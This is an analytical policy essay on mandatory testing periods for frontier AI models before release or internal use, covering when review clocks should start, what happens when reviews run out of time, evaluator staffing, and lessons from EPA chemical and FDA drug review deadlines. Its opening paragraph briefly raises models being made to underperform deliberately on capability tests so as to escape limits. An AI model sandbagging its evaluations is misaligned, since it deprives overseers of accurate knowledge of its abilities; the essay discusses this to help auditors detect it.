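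Models also differ in how much testing they need. A small update to a weak model needs less than the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, and a single period long enough for that model would waste time on the update. GitHub doesn't delay security updates at all, because that would leave a known flaw open, and there is a similar case for speeding up an update that repairs a dangerous fault in an AI model. Wang exempts models below a certain capability, and Anthropic applies its 14 days only to models that advance the frontier. These distinctions are sensible, but they give developers a reason to understate what a model can do. The AI Futures Project expects that companies facing limits tied to capability might deliberately make their models underperform. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks and by having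 AI auditors review the company's research for signs of it.

Some evidence suggests that developers won't allow enough time for testing on their own. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that no company wants to slow down first because its rivals could use the time to win customers, investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

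Developers sometimes wait without a law requiring it, though. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic chose its 14 days voluntarily. So the claim that developers never give time is too strong, but it is more convincing to say that nobody can rely on them to do so, since a company can cancel a voluntary wait whenever it becomes expensive.

A law can more easily make a developer wait than make the developer or the evaluators use the time well. The developer might give access late, supply a version of the model that refuses most questions, or take a week to answer the evaluators. In METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the most critical answers took five days, which would be half of Wang's initial ten-day period. thezvi raises a related worry about the testing requirements in Amodei's essay, writing that the major laboratories already test their models but that this doesn't mean the tests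 have any teeth. A minimum testing period would therefore need accompanying obligations, such as working access from the start, a version without refusals and prompt answers to questions.

The last claim, that a date is easier to check than quality, is the best reason to use days, because people who disagree about whether a model is safe enough can still agree that 30 days have passed. The AI Futures Project would ideally use a condition instead, with independent assessors estimating how much risk a company's work creates and the government setting a limit. But it acknowledges that such estimates are subjective, that companies would press assessors for favourable ones, and that a hostile government could abuse them.

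They can agree only if they know when the 30 days began and what the developer did with the model in the meantime. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders know neither about Anthropic's 14 days. Amodei's essay doesn't say that anybody checks the period or publishes a log of which jobs used the new model, and the company itself decides what counts as capability or safety work. The essay does say that an independent evaluator could judge that distinction. It also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which Tech Trenches cites to criticize the 14-day trial.

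Wang's hash would prevent a developer from claiming an earlier start, because the count begins on the day of filing, and filing late would only lengthen the developer's own wait. But the hash wouldn't show whether employees used the checkpoint before the wait was over. To establish that, the auditor would need reliable logs from the developer's computers and a way to match the weights in use against the hashes on file. thezvi reports that the outside assessors now at OpenAI get access to model checkpoints, so that kind of check is at least conceivable. Amodei's rule is harder to police, because the auditor would also need to know what employees were using the model for.

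### When the count should start

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project count from the end of training, and Wang counts from the filing of the hash. The end of training is a poor starting point because developers often keep adjusting a model after the main run, and outsiders can't see when they stop. Filing gives a clear date, but it doesn't guarantee that any outside evaluator has the model. Three cases, each with a 30-day period that starts at filing, show how much the choice matters.

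In the first case, the evaluators get access on day 10, so they have 20 days left. If the 30 days are a maximum, the developer benefits from its own delay, because the evaluators lose their influence on day 30 even if they started late. If they are a minimum, the developer gains less from the delay, because it can't launch before day 30, but it still avoids ten days of outside testing. With Wang's initial X of 10, outside evaluators who got access on day 10 would have no time before internal use began.

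Counting the 30 days from access would correct this, because they would end on day 40. Under either kind of rule, the developer would then lose the time taken up by its own delay. The count should start only once the model works properly in the evaluators' own tools. The auditor should record that date, because the developer would prefer an earlier date than the evaluators would.

In the second case, the developer replaces the checkpoint on day 25. If the count continues, the evaluators have five days with the model the public will get, and a developer could exploit this by submitting a weak version and swapping in a stronger one near the end. Wang's rule prevents this because new weights have a new hash and start their own count. With X at 30, the developer could use the old checkpoint from day 30 but would have to wait until day 55 to use the new one.

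A full restart can also cause a long delay when a developer repairs a fault. After SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, OpenAI gave SecureBio updated launch configurations on 6 November. If that change had restarted a 30-day count, OpenAI could not have launched before 6 December, 19 days later than it did. A developer facing such a delay might leave a moderate fault alone. A count based on hashes has the opposite weakness, since it wouldn't restart if the developer changed the filters around the model but not the weights.

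Wang also mentions the option of counting from any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the developer deploys. The count could then continue after a small repair, provided a quick retest showed no change in the model's abilities and the evaluators got a short extra period to check the new safeguards. SecureBio did this kind of check on GPT-6.2 Astra in a week. The evaluators or the auditor, not the developer, would have to decide which checkpoints are similar enough.

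In the third case, the evaluators finish on day 5. The developer can launch that day under a maximum deadline, if nothing else is delaying the release, but has to wait another 25 days under a minimum testing period. The evaluators could use that time to write new tasks, but for a minor update there may be nothing left worth testing.

Counting from the first similar checkpoint would avoid much of this waiting. If the developer gave the evaluators such a checkpoint 25 days before the final version was ready, five days of testing on the final version would complete the 30 days. The developer would therefore have a good reason to give evaluators early access. If the final version turned out to be much more capable than the checkpoint, the count would restart on the day the evaluators received the final version.

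## What happens when the review period ends unfinished

A review period needs an expiry rule, which determines what happens if time runs out before the evaluators finish. Under release by default, the developer may launch anyway. Under refusal by default, it must wait until the evaluators are done. Under escalation, the decision passes to a higher authority, such as the head of the agency or a minister. A minimum testing period with no release condition amounts to release by default, because the developer can launch once the period ends, even if testing is unfinished.

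The rule matters most when the evaluator has too few staff. Under release by default, the public gets a model that the evaluators haven't fully tested. Under refusal by default, the developer loses sales while it waits, and customers go without a model they could have used. Under escalation, a senior official has to decide from an incomplete report, and probably knows less about the model than the evaluators do.

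### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law published on 2 June, proposes release by default. The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a launch. The developer would decide whether to launch, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

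OpenAI proposes that Congress set a time limit for evaluations but doesn't suggest how long it should be. It writes that "developers should be permitted to deploy without penalty" if CAISI "fails to complete an evaluation within the defined time period" because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints".

CAISI couldn't block the launch in any case, but after the deadline the developer no longer has to wait for the findings or answer them in public. Those two duties are most of what makes the evaluation mandatory. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI would finish its work after the launch or publish whatever it had completed. The phrase "other constraints" is also loose enough that it could cover a CAISI team that lost a week because the access the developer provided didn't work.

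OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen CAISI by making it permanent and funding it properly, with faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers. Under its proposal, developers would have to undergo evaluation only once CAISI had the capacity. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that launched after a missed deadline might therefore lose government customers, unless another organisation's evaluation counted.

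The main criticism of the deadline comes from Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that has the same title as the blueprint. Khan argues that the deadline removes the requirement just when CAISI is overloaded, so "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". She would either match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

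Khan also objects to the lack of any power to stop a release. (Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block one.) Developers would still have to disclose findings and face liability for severe harm, which she thinks is workable for most of the framework, but liability can't undo a catastrophe. She does see legitimate value in not placing a single government censor between a company and its release.

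thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, defends the design on practical grounds. A mandatory evaluation is hard to argue against if it has a time limit and doesn't block release by itself. If the results were alarming enough, thezvi expects the national security agencies and the White House to act with or without specific legal authority, and the major developers to cooperate. That may be right, but it depends on there being results. If CAISI is too busy to start on a model, nobody in government will have anything to be alarmed by.

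Outsiders can't tell how the White House's voluntary testing framework deals with missed deadlines, because officials had still not published it when CBS News reported on it in September.

### How many teams an evaluator needs

Suppose a law covers 30 models a year, six from each of the roughly five frontier developers that Khan counts. Each evaluation takes one team 30 days, so the year's work comes to 900 team-days. A team that works every day of the year supplies 365, so the evaluator needs about two and a half teams. Two teams can complete about 24 evaluations, which leaves six unfinished.

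Under release by default, those six models reach the public without a full evaluation, but no backlog builds up, because each model leaves the queue at its deadline. Under refusal by default, the six carry over into the next year, and the same two teams have to evaluate them along with that year's models. The wait grows by nearly three months each year and is more than a year long after five years, even though the evaluator is short of only half a team. Under escalation, a senior official gets six unfinished files a year.

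If the 30 days are working days and a team has 225 working days a year after holidays and training, reviewing 30 models a year takes four teams.

Launches that fall close together make the shortage worse. If three developers submit models on the same Monday, the two teams take one each, and nobody starts on the third until its 30 days are over. Hiring another team would be enough for that week, but not for a week with four submissions.

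A formula that the engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges gives a rough idea of the effect of uneven timing. Suppose the 30 models arrive at random over the year, and a team takes on a model only if it is free that day, because otherwise it couldn't finish in time. If every model got a team at once, the average number of evaluations in progress, a, would be 900/365, or about 2.47. With two teams, the share of models that arrive when both teams are busy is (a²/2) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2), or about 47%. About 14 models a year would therefore miss out, compared with six if they arrived evenly. With three teams, about eight would still miss out, although three teams could handle 36 evenly spaced models a year. It would take five teams to reduce the number that miss out to about two.

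The real number could be higher or lower. Developers react to each other's launches, so submissions may cluster more than random arrivals would. But developers could book slots months ahead, and the evaluator could split a team in a busy week. Five teams would have no model to evaluate more than half the time. They could spend that time building new tests, though a budget committee might see it as waste.

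Khan's time-limited extension would help with clustering. With 30 more days, the first team to finish could evaluate the third model from the busy Monday by day 60. The extension wouldn't solve a permanent shortage, because the queue would keep growing until evaluations missed the extended deadlines too.

CAISI's current $10 million a year is far below what such a law would probably require. According to Khan, a draft House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies about $100 million. She expects paying for experts to be the hardest part, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. Faster hiring rules would not close the gap with industry pay. CAISI has also lost two directors since April. The government fired the first within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned a few months later, the Associated Press reports.

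### What silence has meant for new chemicals

The United States has tried both release by default and refusal by default in its review of new chemicals. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it started making a new chemical. The law firm K&L Gates (2016) explains that the company could go ahead if the EPA didn't reject the application in that time. When the EPA had too little information about a chemical, it typically dropped the chemical from further review, according to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2016), and the company could start making it when the period ended.

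Congress reversed the default in June 2016, so a missed deadline no longer allows a company to start making a new chemical. Under the amended law, *15 USC Ch. 53 Toxic Substances Control* (2016), the company must give 90 days' notice and wait until the EPA has reviewed the notice and made a determination. If the EPA lacks the information to judge the chemical, it must issue an order prohibiting or limiting the chemical.

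Under the old law, the EPA paid close attention to the 90-day deadline and missed it by mistake in only a few cases, practitioners recalled in Bloomberg Environment Insights (2018). In October 2016 the EPA (2016) still expected to give every new submission a final or interim determination within 90 days. But for the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022, it typically met the deadline less than 10% of the time, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. There were 1,163 of these reviews, and between 53% and 90% took 181 days or more, the National Law Review reports.

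In early 2026 the American Chemistry Council, an industry association with an interest in faster reviews, counted 446 chemicals under EPA review. Only 37 were still within their 90 days, and 307 had been waiting for a year or more. By June the EPA had slightly reduced its backlog, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* notes that the law lets the EPA extend a review to 180 days, and that the agency often gets the applicant's permission to take longer. Applicants have little reason to refuse, because they can't sell the chemical without a determination.

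The new default may not be the only cause of the delays, because Congress also gave the EPA much more work in 2016. Before then the agency could meet its deadline by doing nothing, whereas now it has to reach a formal conclusion on every chemical. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that the EPA has pointed to shortages of staff and money, while GAO faulted the lack of a standardised review process. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified to the Senate for an industry coalition, blamed ambiguous terms in the statute. The record shows that an agency can stay slow for ten years while companies wait, but not how much of the delay the default itself caused.

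Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 reported late reviews, 11 said the process had harmed relations with customers and 10 said it had hurt them financially. The sample is too small to represent the industry, and GAO didn't check all of these claims. Six of the manufacturers said the process favoured existing chemicals over new ones. That also harms the public if the new chemical is safer than the one it would replace. Similarly, an AI model with weak safeguards could stay on sale while its safer successor waited for an evaluator.

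Refusal by default would also protect the public less from AI models than from chemicals, because a company can't manufacture an unreviewed chemical at all, whereas a developer could still use an unreviewed model internally.

Congress is again debating what should happen when the EPA doesn't finish a review in time. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) covers a March hearing on a draft bill. Senator Alex Padilla worried that the draft would allow new chemicals onto the market when "a critically understaffed EPA" couldn't finish its analysis in time. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemical safety office under President Biden, compared this to a return to the 1976 law. Bergeson & Campbell, the law firm where Engler works, disagreed with that reading and thought the draft would allow this only in one special pathway.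 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked Congress to consider "deemed approvals" when the EPA fails to act, or a further fixed period in which the agency must decide on the evidence it has.

A House draft takes a milder approach. According to JD Supra's *House Releases Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, the head of the EPA would have to issue a statement for every late review and could not delegate the task. A missed deadline would not transfer the decision, so the chemical would still have to wait, but a senior official would have to answer for the delay. Congress has since postponed changes to the law.

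### Who gains from a delay

The best argument for release by default is that it pushes a slow agency to finish on time. Evaluators have a strong reason to finish by day 30 if their findings will lose most of their influence then, and the EPA's attention to its old deadline is consistent with this. But deadlines can put pressure on an agency without release by default. US drug reviewers have deadlines too, and missing one doesn't lead to automatic approval.

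Release by default also rewards a developer who stalls. If the developer takes ten days to provide working access and another five to answer essential questions, the evaluators lose half of a 30-day period, and the developer may launch without a completed evaluation. The law could prevent the loss of the first ten days by starting the count only when access works. It would have to address the other five by denying automatic permission to a developer that caused the delay. OpenAI's blueprint contains no such exception.

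Refusal by default reverses these incentives. Each day of delay costs the developer money, so it will want to answer questions quickly. The evaluators lose nothing by taking another week, and they can nearly always find something else to test. A government could also hold back a company it disliked by leaving the review unfinished, without finding any fault with the company's model. That risk is serious for a federal law, which thezvi warns officials might enforce selectively.

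The expiry rule might also affect the evaluator's budget. If models are released by default, Congress can save money on evaluators without anybody noticing a problem until a dangerous model gets out. Refusal by default gives developers a reason to lobby for more evaluators, because they are the ones waiting. The chemicals case suggests that this incentive isn't enough. Freedhoff told the Senate that about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in the past year. In September Congress extended the agency's power to charge fees under the chemicals law only until 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Waiting companies can also lobby to weaken the review, and weakening it may cost Congress less than funding it.

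Under escalation, neither side wins automatically, but the outcome depends heavily on who decides. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to two officials there. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could politicise decisions and mute findings in deference to the industry. If unfinished reviews went to the same office, lobbying would influence those decisions most, because they would have the least evidence behind them.

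A law could set different defaults for different models. It could allow release at the deadline if the evaluators had already established that the new model was no more capable than its predecessor and had found no serious fault. It could require the developer to wait if the evaluators had an unresolved finding or hadn't tested for a major risk such as biological weapons. Evaluators often know this much before they finish, as SecureBio did four days into its work on GPT-6.2 Astra. Choosing a default is difficult when no team has had time to examine the model, because officials would have only the developer's own tests to go on.

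## Whether deadlines make reviews faster

US drug reviewers have worked to deadlines since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Approvals became much faster after the Act, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also added about a thousand people to its drug reviews, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup came from the deadlines.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

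Before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, critics complained that the FDA was too slow to approve drugs, even those it eventually accepted. Under the Act, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and in return the FDA agrees to finish reviews within set times. *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the FDA may use the fees only for drug review and that they must add to existing funding for that work.

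The FDA's original goals were to review standard drugs within 12 months and priority drugs, which it expects to be significantly better than existing treatments, within 6 months. A revision in 1997 cut the standard goal to 10 months. The FDA has to meet each goal for 90% of applications.

A company can't sell its drug just because the FDA has missed a deadline. But the agency risks embarrassment, pressure from Congress and possibly the loss of tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who led that study, says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that missing any single deadline mainly damages the FDA's reputation, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as the date approaches.

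The Act also protects the ordinary budget for drug review. If the FDA spends less than a set minimum of its own money on these reviews, it can't collect or use the fees and would have to lay off reviewers.

### How approval times changed

GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) covers the first decade of the programme. It gives these median approval times, in months, for drugs and biologics (such as gene therapies).

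| Year of approval | Standard drugs | Priority drugs | Biologics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27 | 21 | 15 |
| 1995 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| 1997 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 1999 | 14 | 6 | 17 |
| 2001 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

The first row mostly reflects the old system, because a drug approved in 1993 after 27 months had entered review before the Act passed. From that baseline, the median fell by nearly half for standard drugs and by more than two thirds for priority drugs.

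Biologics came under the same Act but show no clear improvement. The FDA approved few of them each year, so the medians fluctuate. Some companies also struggled to show that they could make the product consistently, a problem that a deadline for reviewers doesn't address.

### More staff or tighter deadlines

The number of people working on drug and biologic reviews rose from about 1,300 to about 2,300 between 1993 and 2001. Carpenter et al. (2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, before and after the Act, and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money available for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from fees or taxes.

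Outsourcing-Pharma reported this study under the headline *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), which is easy to misread. The Act paid for many of the extra staff, so it could still have made reviews faster that way. The study's estimate of a 3.3-month reduction per 100 extra staff also can't be extrapolated very far, because a thousand more reviewers would then cut 33 months from a process that took 27. The first few hundred extra reviewers probably helped more than the last few hundred.

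Not everyone accepts that money was the main constraint. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, there is little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget affected the speed of review before the fees began. Some experts discussed in the article think the fees worked by giving the agency new financial rewards and new political pressure to move faster.

The best evidence that deadlines have an effect of their own comes from the timing of approvals. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it hadn't yet approved, controlling for staff numbers. Under the six-month goal for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and nearly twelve times as likely as in month eight. Before the Act, approval was less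 likely in month six than in either of those months. For standard drugs, the likelihood of approval peaked in month 12 under the 12-month goal and in month 10 after the goal became 10 months, although the drop after month 10 was not statistically clear.

Staffing can't easily explain a peak that moves with the deadline. But we can't infer from a peak how much the average review shortened, because reviewers might delay decisions they could have made earlier. Under the 10-month goal, the estimated approval rate for standard drugs in months eight and nine was zero. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that the deadlines speed up approval. He still suggested relying more on stable growth in the FDA's resources, partly because drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

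A deadline can also speed up a review by making managers move staff to that review, which leaves fewer people for other work. In 1996 and 1997, the FDA spent 23% and 18% more of its own budget on drug review than the Act required, and an official told GAO that this was because the agency was so focused on meeting its goals. Between 1992 and 2000, FDA staff outside drug and biologic review fell from 7,736 to 6,571. The FDA cut back on reviews of generic and over-the-counter products and on factory inspections, although it was also paying for staff pay rises that Congress hadn't funded.

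The years after 1997 come closest to a test of tighter deadlines without matching money. The FDA had to finish standard reviews two months sooner and meet new deadlines for dealing with companies during drug development. It handled 1,471 meeting requests in 2001. Fee income over five years was about $57 million below the FDA's estimate, but staff numbers and total spending still grew, so this isn't a clean test. The median approval time for standard drugs stayed at 13 or 14 months, and for those with a new active ingredient it rose from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 in 2000 and 2001.

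The FDA sometimes let deadlines slip when it was short of staff. Pink Sheet's *FDA PDUFA Performance Hampered By Inadequate Staffing* reported that staffing problems were affecting the agency's ability to meet its goals as the fourth version of the programme began, after Congress renewed the Act in 2007. By spring 2008 the agency had begun to follow the goals less strictly. The EPA fell much further behind its deadline for new chemicals after Congress gave it more work in 2016.

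### Meeting a deadline without approving sooner

A drug's total delay includes the wait for an available reviewer, the review, the company's replies and any repeat submissions. The deadlines cover only the FDA's share. They can reduce waiting inside the agency, but they don't oblige a company to answer quickly or submit a good application.

Suppose a company applies on 1 January for approval of a standard drug with a new active ingredient. The FDA's 10-month review goal for such drugs now starts after a 60-day filing period, so the deadline falls around the end of the year. On the last day, the FDA sends the company a list of problems to fix. The company replies five months later, which starts a new six-month goal, and the FDA approves the drug when those six months end. Approval has taken about 23 months, even though the FDA met both deadlines.

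The FDA can meet its review deadline without approving a drug, because the goal is to act on the application. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts an approval, a request for changes or a withdrawal by the company as an action. In the programme's first decade, the FDA could issue an "approvable letter", which told the company that it would approve the drug once certain issues were resolved. GAO found that reviewers who finished their assessment late might have too little time to settle those issues before the deadline. The letter let them meet the goal without making a final decision.

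Both the FDA and the industry acknowledged that applications were going through more rounds so that the agency could meet its goals. In 1998, 54% of the standard applications that won approval did so in the first round. By 2001 this had fallen to 37%, and the share that needed a third round had risen from 12% to 27%. Some of these applications must have had serious faults that extra review time would not have fixed. But if a reviewer needed only three more weeks, sending the application back could easily delay the company by several months.

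A slightly longer first round may therefore lead to earlier approval. The review period for new active ingredients now starts after the filing period, so the FDA has about 12 months after receiving a standard application, much as it did under the original goal. Citeline's *PDUFA V 'Program' First-Cycle Approval Rates Significantly Higher For All Applications* reported that first-round approvals had risen under the review model for these drugs and for novel biologics. Across all applications filed in fiscal year 2024, preliminary first-round approval rates were 76% for priority drugs and 68% for standard ones. The standard rate varies a good deal, and the FDA had reported only 56% for the year before. These percentages are based on every application filed, whereas GAO's are based only on those eventually approved, so the improvement since 2001 is probably larger than it looks. The extra two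 months may not account for all of the improvement, because the FDA had also agreed in the meantime to warn companies about deficiencies earlier.

Delay can also move to the period before the review clock starts. GAO's *FDA User Fees* (1994) concluded that the figures the FDA had to report were not enough to judge whether the Act was getting drugs to patients sooner. It recommended that Congress also require data on the investigational phase, when companies test a drug before applying for approval. If reviewers expected more evidence from that phase, the review could become shorter while patients waited just as long. The FDA's performance figures also leave out applications that it refuses to file because they are incomplete, which makes its record look better, although refusing a hopeless application early is sensible.

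### What patients gained

Earlier approval can save lives if the drug works. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access under the Act saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. A life-year is one extra year of life for one person. The study used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals. It converted the economic value of earlier access into health benefits, so the estimates are not counts of patients who survived.

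The study estimated the offsetting loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 life-years. It called this an extreme upper bound because the calculation attributed every withdrawal to the Act and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Those assumptions raise the estimated loss, but the bound still depends on a good count of the people these drugs harmed. If the count included only 40% of the life-years lost, the corrected figure would be 140,000, equal to the lower estimate of the benefit. A single dangerous drug taken by millions of people could make that much difference.

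The estimate also covers the Act as a whole, including the staff that the fees paid for. It is a good reason to care about delay, but we can't tell from it how many of those life-years Congress could have saved by imposing deadlines alone.

### The staff losses of 2025

The FDA now meets most of its deadlines. It met all 10 of its review goals for applications and other submissions from fiscal year 2024. For example, it reviewed 38 of 40 priority applications for new active ingredients and biologics on time. Provisional results for the following year show it meeting 8 of 10 goals. It missed the other two because one late review in each category, out of seven and six completed, brought the on-time rate below 90%.

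The FDA kept meeting nearly all its review deadlines in 2025, even though thousands of staff left the agency. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* relays this finding from an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 novel drugs and biologics approved that year. It is some evidence against the view that speed depends mainly on staff numbers, but the departures may have mostly spared the people who do the reviews, or the effects may take longer to appear.

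FDA drug reviews showed some sign of strain by the third quarter of 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*, the investment bank RBC Capital Markets found that the share of missed deadlines had risen to 11%, from an average of 4%. The approval rate had dropped from about 87% to 73%, and letters requesting changes had risen to 15% of outcomes. One quarter contains too few decisions to establish a trend, but the on-time rate alone would understate any slowdown because letters requesting changes count as meeting the deadline.

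### What could speed up AI testing

There is no comparable record for AI, and the work is different. Drug reviewers mostly examine trials that the company finished before it applied. AI evaluators have to produce much of their evidence during the review by running the model, so hiring more people to read the results can't speed up the whole process.

Suppose a model waits 20 days for an available team of evaluators, the team tests it for 10 days, and the developer then takes 5 days to answer essential questions. Adding another team could eliminate most of the 20-day wait. A deadline might do the same if the evaluator has idle staff or can move people from less urgent work, but CAISI may not have many people to move, and moving them could leave nobody to design the next set of tests. A deadline for the developer's answers could save a few more days. The 10 days of testing are harder to shorten,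 because once the evaluators are doing as many runs at once as they can, they can only save time by doing fewer tests or reading fewer transcripts.

An AI evaluator can also meet a deadline without reaching a conclusion, by publishing a report that says the model needs more testing. When the FDA sends back an application, the drug stays off the market and patients wait longer for it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model with important questions still open, and CAISI would count as on time whether or not it had answered them. A law meant to speed up testing would need to require records of how long each model waited for a testing team, how long the developer took to answer the team, and how long any retest took. A deadline is most likely to help when the delay comes from waiting for a team or for the developer.

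## Whether deadlines make reviewers rush

In their 2012 study of the FDA, Carpenter and colleagues argue that deadlines push reviewers who are short of time to do a worse review rather than finish late, because a missed deadline is obvious and quickly punished. A poor decision hurts the agency only if somebody notices the error, which may take years or never happen. The fees that the FDA could lose by missing its goals covered about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

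A deadline makes reviewers rush only if it is shorter than the time they would otherwise take. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a dean who tells professors to spend no more than 30 minutes on a term paper before grading it. Professors who used to spend 15 minutes carry on as before, but those who used to spend an hour have to cut something.

The pressure also drops suddenly once the deadline has passed. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) point out in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* that under a 12-month goal, a drug in its thirteenth month can no longer count as on time, so the FDA has much less reason to hurry it. If a reviewer has one application due in two weeks and another that is already a month late, a day saved on either would help equally toward an average review time, but only a day saved on the first would help meet a deadline. Any carelessness should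 therefore be concentrated among drugs approved just before a deadline.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Drug approvals had bunched in the last two months before the deadline. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) counted how many of the drugs approved in those months had a severe safety problem after they went on sale, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on its label. They first reported a rate of 14%, compared with 3% for drugs approved at other times.

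The FDA said it couldn't replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and two colleagues identified mistakes in the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter replied in July 2008 with corrected figures, his raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The rate for drugs approved near the deadline was therefore three times as high, down from nearly five times before the correction.

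These percentages come from very few drugs, about 13 in the first group and 11 in the second. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points. The dispute about a handful of records matters because, if the FDA had in fact approved four of the 13 outside the two-month window, the difference would shrink to about four points, which could easily be chance.

Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, also said that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's corrected data put only 88 of 314 there, or 28%. They may have counted differently. In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues counted months from the company's first submission. If the FDA sent a drug back for changes and then approved it on the day of its second-round deadline, they would put it in the comparison group, although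 its reviewers had also been working to a deadline. If the 2008 study used the same method, it partly compared drugs that went through one round of review with drugs that went through several. Its result would still suggest that more scrutiny makes drugs safer, but it would be weaker evidence that reviewers got careless in the final weeks.

The 2012 study covered 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It controlled for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's previous approvals. The table compares drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with the rest. The confidence intervals were calculated from the study's coefficients and standard errors.

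| Later event | Drugs approved near the deadline, relative to others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form from sale | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Even the figure for withdrawals, the most alarming in the table, is compatible with an increase of only about 50%. The 2012 study doesn't independently confirm the 2008 one, because most of the drugs must be the same, but it does show that the association holds under several ways of analysing the data. Carpenter and colleagues found no statistically significant result in the opposite direction in any of their checks.

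### What hurried reviewers leave out

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. The label tells doctors how to use the drug safely and which patients shouldn't take it. In 2003, government inspectors surveyed FDA staff, who worried they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors were concerned that deadlines led the agency to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process".

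This explanation fits the black-box warnings well, because each one corrects a label, but fits the withdrawals less well, because some of the drugs would have been withdrawn even with a more careful label.

The study also found that among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to have gone before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who discuss the drug in public. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were also less likely to have had a committee review than drugs approved at other times, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Missing a committee meeting probably means missing a discussion of the label. In a sample of 26 meetings in 2008, members discussed the label every time, and the discussion was cursory only twice.

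Carpenter and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They did not test whether the drugs reviewed without a committee meeting were the ones that later had problems. The FDA could also have had good reasons to hold fewer meetings, for example if its larger staff had more of the necessary expertise.

### Month-ends and holidays

Reviewers also seem to rush before dates that have no legal significance. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studied 3,312 US drug approvals from between 1980 and 2016, and 4,871 approvals from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the others, compared with the roughly 8% it would have if approvals were spread evenly across the year. US regulators also approved about 45% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

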